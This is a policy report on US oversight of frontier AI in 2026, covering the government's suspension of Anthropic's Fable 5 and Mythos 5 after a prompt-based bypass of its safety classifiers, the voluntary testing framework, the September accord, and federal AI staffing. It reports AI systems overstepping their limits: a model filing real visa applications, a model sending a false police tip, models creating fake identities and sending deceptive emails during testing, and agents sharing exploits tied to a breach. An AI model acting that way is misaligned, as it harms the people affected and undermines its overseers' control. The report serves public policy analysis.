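Access outside the government was growing faster than officials liked. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But *The Washington Post* reported that the additions damaged trust and that the NSA was urging emergency export controls even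 before the next models appeared. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) includes this account in its reconstruction of the June crisis.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

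Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

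Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

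Accounts of June 12 differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

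Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment, whereas most export controls are published rules that apply to every company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

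The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Access therefore required a license for foreign users in the United States and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

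### Who had assessed the weakness

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Judging how serious this was required finding out whether their technique unlocked the underlying model's special abilities or only abilities that other models already had.

Anthropic tested this and summarized the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable's deliberately cautious classifiers would normally have blocked.

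Anthropic had an interest in getting its model back, but one outside expert agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, so this was an informed second opinion but not an independent investigation.

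The government's own assessment is much harder to trace. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When lawmakers pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this function belonged to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter. The known examinations were these:

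| Who | What they examined | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview; Fable 5's safeguards before launch | A detailed report on Mythos Preview; Anthropic's summary of the Fable tests |
| CAISI | Mythos Preview; Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Scores for Mythos Preview in July; Anthropic's account of CAISI's view of the safeguards |
| NSA | Was using Mythos Preview by April | Press reports only |
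| Amazon | Fable 5's safeguards after launch | Other people's descriptions of its report |
| Anthropic | Amazon's finding, which it repeated on other models | A summary of the results |
| Luta Security | Amazon's written report | Moussouris's comments |

On June 18, six days after the government withdrew a product with a vast number of users, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick basic questions about the decision. They requested the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether models still on sale had the same abilities and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

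### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current model can meet that standard, and Anthropic had acknowledged this when it launched Fable.

The government made its first concession on June 26, when Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", or the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, and had found the safeguards appropriate. His letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

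Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

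Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted.

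### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The first provision concerns only particular countries, but Lutnick's order also restricted Canadians and Britons. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

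A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as an export. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, a sign that existing law did not already cover it.

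The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail in court, because the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

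The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed for, say, cyberattack tools. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In it, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or tools, which makes the case for the order's legality look weak. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the suit was still pending when Lutnick lifted the controls.

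### Necessary speed or a drastic decision

David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the order by saying that a trusted partner had shown how to turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Another person familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused the model.

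This argument has some merit. Anthropic had argued for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and the British tests supported its view of how powerful they were. On June 12, officials could not easily have known how extensive the bypass was. Executive Order 14409, issued ten days earlier, did not authorize them to compel a pause, so they used another power they thought they had.

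Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. But it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party.

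Anthropic's technical case is stronger than the administration's. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. But that claim is about the underlying model and does not establish whether Amazon's technique released any of the abilities that set the model apart. Anthropic published evidence that it did not, and the administration gave no technical rebuttal. The administration could easily have defended pausing Fable for a few days while CAISI repeated Amazon's test, but keeping it off the market for more than two weeks without publishing a reason is much harder to justify.

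The bypass also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were also concerned about unauthorized Chinese access. That would fit the dispute over the Glasswing list, the military intelligence provision and Lutnick's later reference to diversion. It would also make export law a less odd choice, since export law targets foreign access, while a working jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of a criminal in the United States. If Chinese access was the real concern, though, restricting particular customers or countries would have addressed it with far less disruption.

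Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The fairly quick settlement, which included security conditions, suggests that punishment was not the only motive. But without a published assessment, the administration could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

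### What the government had and what it lacked

The government had more capacity than its chaotic response suggests. The NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview within weeks, and the government took part in testing Fable's safeguards before launch. CAISI had staff who could test a repaired safeguard within days. Lutnick had enough authority in practice to take a leading model off the market in an evening, whether or not a court would have upheld the action.

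The government lacked a reliable connection between the testers and the officials who made the decision. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, because an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Such a letter suits a suspicious shipment of chips, where delay is harmful and the facts are fairly simple. But this case involved a disputed technical finding about a product used worldwide, and the letter let the government skip the agencies most likely to have an informed opinion.

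Officials also had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and few remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this gap the main lesson. Anthropic has since begun drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. These criteria are sensible, and Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first, but the companies are writing a measure that would apply to their own products.

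The government was also short of money and independence. CISA was shrinking when it most needed to learn about a new kind of threat, and the government first heard of the bypass from a company with at least $13 billion invested in the developer. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to provide technical staff to work beside government evaluators and computing power for government tests. A center with a budget of $15 million a year can use this help, but accepting it makes the center more dependent on a company whose models it has to evaluate.

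## The voluntary testing framework of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was meant to handle such models more calmly. Under it, AI companies can let the government test their most capable models before release, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Officials finished the detailed rules by the August 1 deadline but did not publish them. In the autumn, the administration added a safety accord with six companies and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Neither the order nor the accord legally requires companies to do anything.

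### What the order provides for

Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May, but Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of frontier models and directs them to develop a test and a procedure. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.

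A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities separates "covered frontier models" from the rest. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other defense officials. NIST is not listed among those to be consulted, so its testing center has no guaranteed role in the decision.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early. The framework must protect the developer's secrets, including by limiting how the government uses the model.

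One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that part of the order, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. Lutnick could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order.

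### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company is building a closed model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to trusted partners on March 31 and to the public on April 30.

In February the company asks the government whether Heron is covered. To answer, officials need some access to Heron or the company's own test results, although the order provides for the 30 days of access only once a model is covered. Officials then apply the classified benchmark. They share their assessment "as appropriate", so the company may learn whether Heron is covered without learning the benchmark's questions or the threshold. If Heron falls below the threshold, the process ends, even if Heron is very good at helping people make dangerous viruses, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

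If Heron is covered, the company can give it to the government as early as March 1. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a period before launch. While the government tests Heron, the company and officials agree on a list of partners. On March 31 the partners receive the model and start using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

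Suppose that on March 25 the government's testers find a simple prompt that gets around Heron's safeguards. They can tell the company, which will probably want to fix the problem, but the order gives them no power to make it wait. If it refuses to wait, officials face the same choice as on June 12, between doing nothing and using a law written for another purpose. Because the company knows officials could use such a law, its cooperation is somewhat less voluntary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

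### The unpublished rules

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not. Officials briefed a group of companies on August 4. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

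Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that briefing. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit versions as close to launch as possible, and officials from several parts of the administration review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's employees may have only limited access.

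Testing a nearly finished version lets the government examine what customers will get, including the safeguards. But it leaves little time to fix problems, and it misses harm that a model causes inside the company before release. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May, when AI agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving each other notes and sharing partial exploits. A review in the last month before launch could easily come too late to prevent such a breach.

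Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This matters less for Chinese models, which CAISI already tests without needing permission. The gap is more serious for American open-weight models, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies, which makes pre-release access especially valuable. Some companies that make these models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

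The administration has faced pressure to publish the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that favors enforceable federal rules on AI, wrote on X that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on September 9 to release the framework. A month later there were still no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

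### Which companies take part

No official list of participants is public. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the August 4 briefing. The accounts could both be right if officials changed the draft after the July review. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Microsoft among the companies at the briefing, and Axios reported that Nvidia staff took part.

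Nolan wrote that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. The table compares what is known of their involvement with the list of those that signed the accord of September 29:

| Company | Reviewed a draft in July | At the August 4 briefing | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
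| Nvidia | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Yes | No |
| xAI | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

Attending a briefing is weaker evidence of participation than submitting a model. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Wanting access to all models makes some sense, because the NSA has to test some models that fall below its threshold to find out which ones meet it. But the framework gives it access only to the models that companies choose to share.

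### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched in July as Gold Eagle. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute the repairs.

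The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source software groups and companies that run critical infrastructure also take part. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not give figures for how many the initiative had received or helped repair.

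Gold Eagle runs on the government's "existing authorities and resources". The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not requested fiscal year 2027 funding specifically for it, so it may have to compete with the department's other work for money.

Gold Eagle also relies on voluntary reports. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, it will work only if companies have enough confidence in it to report the flaws they discover. Companies have reasons to hesitate. A store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers, and the order gives a consulting role to the NSA, which both exploits software flaws for espionage and defends against them. Companies can also report flaws elsewhere. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes state and private initiatives that have appeared alongside Gold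 Eagle. If reports are scattered among several systems, some of the duplication Gold Eagle was meant to remove will return.

### The September accord

The order concerns what the government can learn about a model's hacking abilities. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and company executives signed on September 29, concerns what companies should do themselves, and covers more kinds of risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

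1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
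4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This sensible structure resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts. The outside auditor is the most valuable part because the other checks all take place within the company. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and nothing in the published outline requires the company to show the results to the government or the public. By contrast, the law requires listed companies to publish audited financial accounts, and regulators can punish false ones.

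The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements for now, but it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, are not among the six signatories. A signatory that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. After the events of June, that risk may be a real deterrent, but only if someone would discover that the audit had been skipped.

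On November 8, it was still unclear how the government would find out. The industry may do the checking itself. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, and Clayton knows the model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it. Unless Congress acted, an AI version would have neither a regulator above it nor the legal backing that the brokers' body has.

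### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the Office of Personnel Management the same year. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The Force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The size of its staff is not public.

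The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for it to settle how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the Force's first tasks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord. Michael will design a system for companies to report incidents. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

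The incident system responds to a case from Anthropic's testing. The company told one of its models to fill out a practice copy of a government visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

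Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that incident reports could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. In their October incident guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA also ask for reports of near misses, because these can reveal a weakness before it does harm. But a candid report also records what a company's engineers knew and when, which could help someone who later sues the company.

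A demand for immediate disclosure also helps only after a company has noticed the problem. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew. Better monitoring inside companies would have saved more time than faster reporting. The accord calls for such monitoring, but the government has not announced a way to check that companies are doing it.

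### Testing by an intelligence agency

Clayton and Michael are intelligence and defense officials, and the NSA decides which models the testing framework covers. By the autumn of 2026, the national security agencies therefore led the oversight of frontier AI, a role the Commerce Department's testing center had partly filled before.

There are good reasons to give the NSA the hacking tests. Its staff break into and defend computer systems, so they can judge whether an attack devised by a model is new or routine. The agency also had access to Mythos Preview well before CISA did. A benchmark that requires working attacks on real software could be dangerous to publish, which is a reason to keep it in a classified setting. The NSA can also compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of what foreign hackers can already do.

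Secure facilities also matter, because testing itself can do damage. In July, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Isolated networks like those intelligence agencies use would make such accidents less likely, although a civilian agency could build them too.

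These arguments are a much weaker defense of the rest of the arrangement. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. The NSA may also want to use the models it tests, which could make it a worse judge of whether they are too dangerous for others. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump directed the national security agencies on June 5 to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff.

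Groups that usually disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. ARI wants stronger rules, while the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favors light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The critics have the better case on the framework itself, which is not classified. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models are eligible, how long reviews take and how the government protects companies' data. CAISI, the civilian testing body, was also reportedly told to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connects that instruction with the order, since the pause was to last while officials implemented the order.

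The framework's exclusive focus on hacking is another weakness. The accord and the Force's planned report both mention biosecurity, but a model's biological abilities do not affect whether it is covered. The testing center can still evaluate those abilities under its own agreements with companies, but its budget is far smaller than an intelligence agency's. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to have the main role so that oversight "can be seen and questioned". The act would create a civilian-led federal framework.

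The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources would support the benchmarking. This may be a practical reason to give the work to the NSA, which can absorb the cost more easily than the Commerce Department's small testing center. But the NSA's budget is classified, so the public cannot see how much the government spends on these tests or whether it is enough.

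The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would leave the final decision to the NSA. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. They depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI companies, so they would be better protected from the industry's influence than from the government's. Using them would also add a step to a review that lasts only 30 days.

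The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would cost little and would not reveal anything about how to attack a computer. It might have eased the dispute over who should have Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have known what to check before giving a firm access, although the criteria would not have settled whether officials' suspicions about that firm were true.

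## Hiring and keeping technical staff in federal agencies

The people who test frontier models for the government could earn far more at the companies that build them. Agencies have struggled for years to compete for these workers, and in 2025 they also lost many of their technical staff. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026), 19,519 technology employees left federal jobs between January 20 and December 31, 2025. Agencies hired only about 2,300, leaving a net loss of 17,228. In 2026 the administration began recruiting again, mainly through the US Tech Force, a program for early-career engineers.

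### Pay and its ceiling

The General Schedule (GS), the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, has 15 grades, each with ten steps. Employees move up a step after a fixed time if their work is acceptable, and move up a grade by promotion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, publishes the rates. Its 2026 rates for Washington start at $121,785 for GS-13 and $169,279 for GS-15, the highest grade.

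Each step in GS-15 adds about $5,640 until the salary reaches a legal ceiling of $197,200, which equals the pay of certain senior political appointees. Employees reach the ceiling at step 6, so steps 6 through 10 all pay the same. Without the ceiling, step 10 would pay about $220,000.

IFP based its cost estimate for the federal testing center on typical technical pay of $195,200, the top GS-15 salary in Washington in 2025, and expects senior researchers and team leads to need more. NIST can pay above the GS ceiling by creating special senior scientific and technical posts, but this helps little because even the government's top career executives earn at most $228,000 in 2026. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in stock, which no agency can offer. Agencies have to attract these researchers with something other than money, such as the chance to test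 every company's models.

### How an agency hires an engineer

Most federal jobs are in the competitive service. To fill one, a manager gets approval for the job and assigns it an official occupation and grade. The agency advertises it, rates the applicants and gives preference to military veterans. The manager then chooses from the best-rated candidates, and the agency checks that person's background.

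The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants agencies to complete the hiring process within 80 days. Joveo's *How to Reduce Federal Time to Hire to 80 Days*, a blog post from a recruiting company, puts the governmentwide figure at roughly 101 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took about 103 days in fiscal year 2024 to fill critical jobs, including those in information technology, according to its inspector general (GAO OIG). Agencies may lose engineers with several offers during a wait that long.

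Agencies have some ways to hire faster. Direct-hire authority, which OPM grants for jobs that are especially hard to fill, lets an agency skip applicant ratings and veterans' preference. Agencies can also set more of their own hiring procedures for jobs in the excepted service. According to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024), OPM allowed direct hiring for certain AI jobs and temporary excepted appointments for people helping to carry out President Biden's AI order.

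An agency can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments can lend staff for up to two years, extendable to four. The act does not cover for-profit companies, so an agency can't use it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI or Google. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited ordinary applicants, guest researchers, and nonprofit partners, and offered work in San Francisco or Washington. IFP considers loans from outside bodies and other agencies a stopgap that could not staff even a minimal version of CAISI.

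Anyone who works on classified tests, such as the NSA's benchmark, also needs a security clearance. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take months. Clearances normally require US citizenship, as do most competitive-service jobs, and many AI researchers are not citizens.

### The AI talent surge

President Biden's October 2023 executive order started an "AI talent surge" across the government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that officials expected the surge to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned 500 more hires between September 2024 and September 2025. President Trump took office about four months into that second period, revoked Biden's order and froze hiring, so agencies probably hired far fewer than the planned 500.

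Job advertisements show how small the surge was. Brookings found that agencies sought AI skills in 318 advertisements in 2024, about 8% of the government's technical job advertisements that year, up from 184 in 2021. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its findings in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

About a third of the AI job advertisements used faster hiring routes, compared with 17% of those for other technical jobs. The special hiring authorities were of some use, but most AI jobs still went through the slower process. Many of the surge's recruits were meant to help agencies use AI, by managing projects or training colleagues, so even if the surge had met its targets, only some of the new staff would have overseen AI companies.

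### The departures of 2025

The administration shrank the workforce by freezing hiring, firing recent recruits, closing teams and offering "deferred resignation". Employees who accepted the offer kept their full salaries until September 30, or until December 31 if they were eligible to retire.

Layoffs account for about 450 of the 19,519 technology departures. OPM expected more than 90% of all federal departures in 2025 to come from voluntary programs and natural attrition. Many former employees dispute the word "voluntary". They told Nextgov/FCW that they left because of toxic workplaces or because they faced layoffs if they refused to resign. The email that first offered deferred resignation warned that the government could not fully assure staff of "the certainty of your position".

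The cuts affected two of the best-known technical teams. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, which built software for other agencies. It had already turned the US Digital Service, whose engineers repaired failing government systems, into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, which led the cuts. Some of the Digital Service's staff lost their jobs, and others resigned.

New recruits were the easiest to dismiss because federal employees have weaker protection during probation, which typically lasts a year and in some agencies up to three. A court ruled that the mass firings of probationary staff were illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of them, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). The firings came soon after the talent surge, so many of its recruits were probably still on probation. Nobody outside the government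 can say how many of them left, because OPM's public data omit many employees' length of service.

At NIST, which houses the federal testing center, more than 700 people left in 2025 and the workforce shrank by 17%. Only about 80 of them took deferred resignation, and the data show no formal layoffs.

OPM's employment data and GAO's audits give the best picture of staff losses. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 major agencies. *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that has criticized the cuts, follows science agencies until August 2026. The Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reprints the journal *Science*'s count of departing researchers. MeriTalk reports GAO's figures for OPM.

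| Group | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at 22 major agencies | 2025 | Nearly 378,000 left and about 127,000 joined | GAO |
| Technology staff | January 20 to December 31, 2025 | 19,519 left; net loss of 17,228 | Nextgov/FCW |
| PhDs in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health | 2025 | 10,109 left, or 14% of those employed at the end of 2024 | Genetic Literacy Project |
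| All staff at science agencies | September 2024 to August 2026 | Down 113,136 (13.4%) | Partnership for Public Service |
| OPM | December 2024 to March 2026 | Down 1,052 (35%) | MeriTalk |

The major agencies hired about one person for every three who left, but among technology staff they hired fewer than one for every eight who left. The two counts use slightly different dates and definitions, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

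Science agencies shrank only slightly more than the federal workforce as a whole, which fell by 12.5% over the same period. The Partnership's figure for science agencies also covers bodies such as the Veterans Health Administration and counts support staff as well as scientists.

The loss of staff at OPM matters because other agencies rely on it for hiring rules and recruiting programs. More than half of the employees who left OPM had at least 11 years of service. In 2023 GAO recommended that OPM draw up a plan to address the government's skills gaps. GAO reported in July 2026 that OPM still had not done so because it was prioritizing other workforce changes.

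The effects on services have been uneven. Nextgov/FCW linked the departures to a stalled overhaul of a disease-tracking system and slower modernization of tax systems. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said in January 2026 that there had been no major system disruptions across the board. That is some reassurance about existing systems, but agencies could keep those running without having anyone who understands a new AI model.

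### What the job titles leave out

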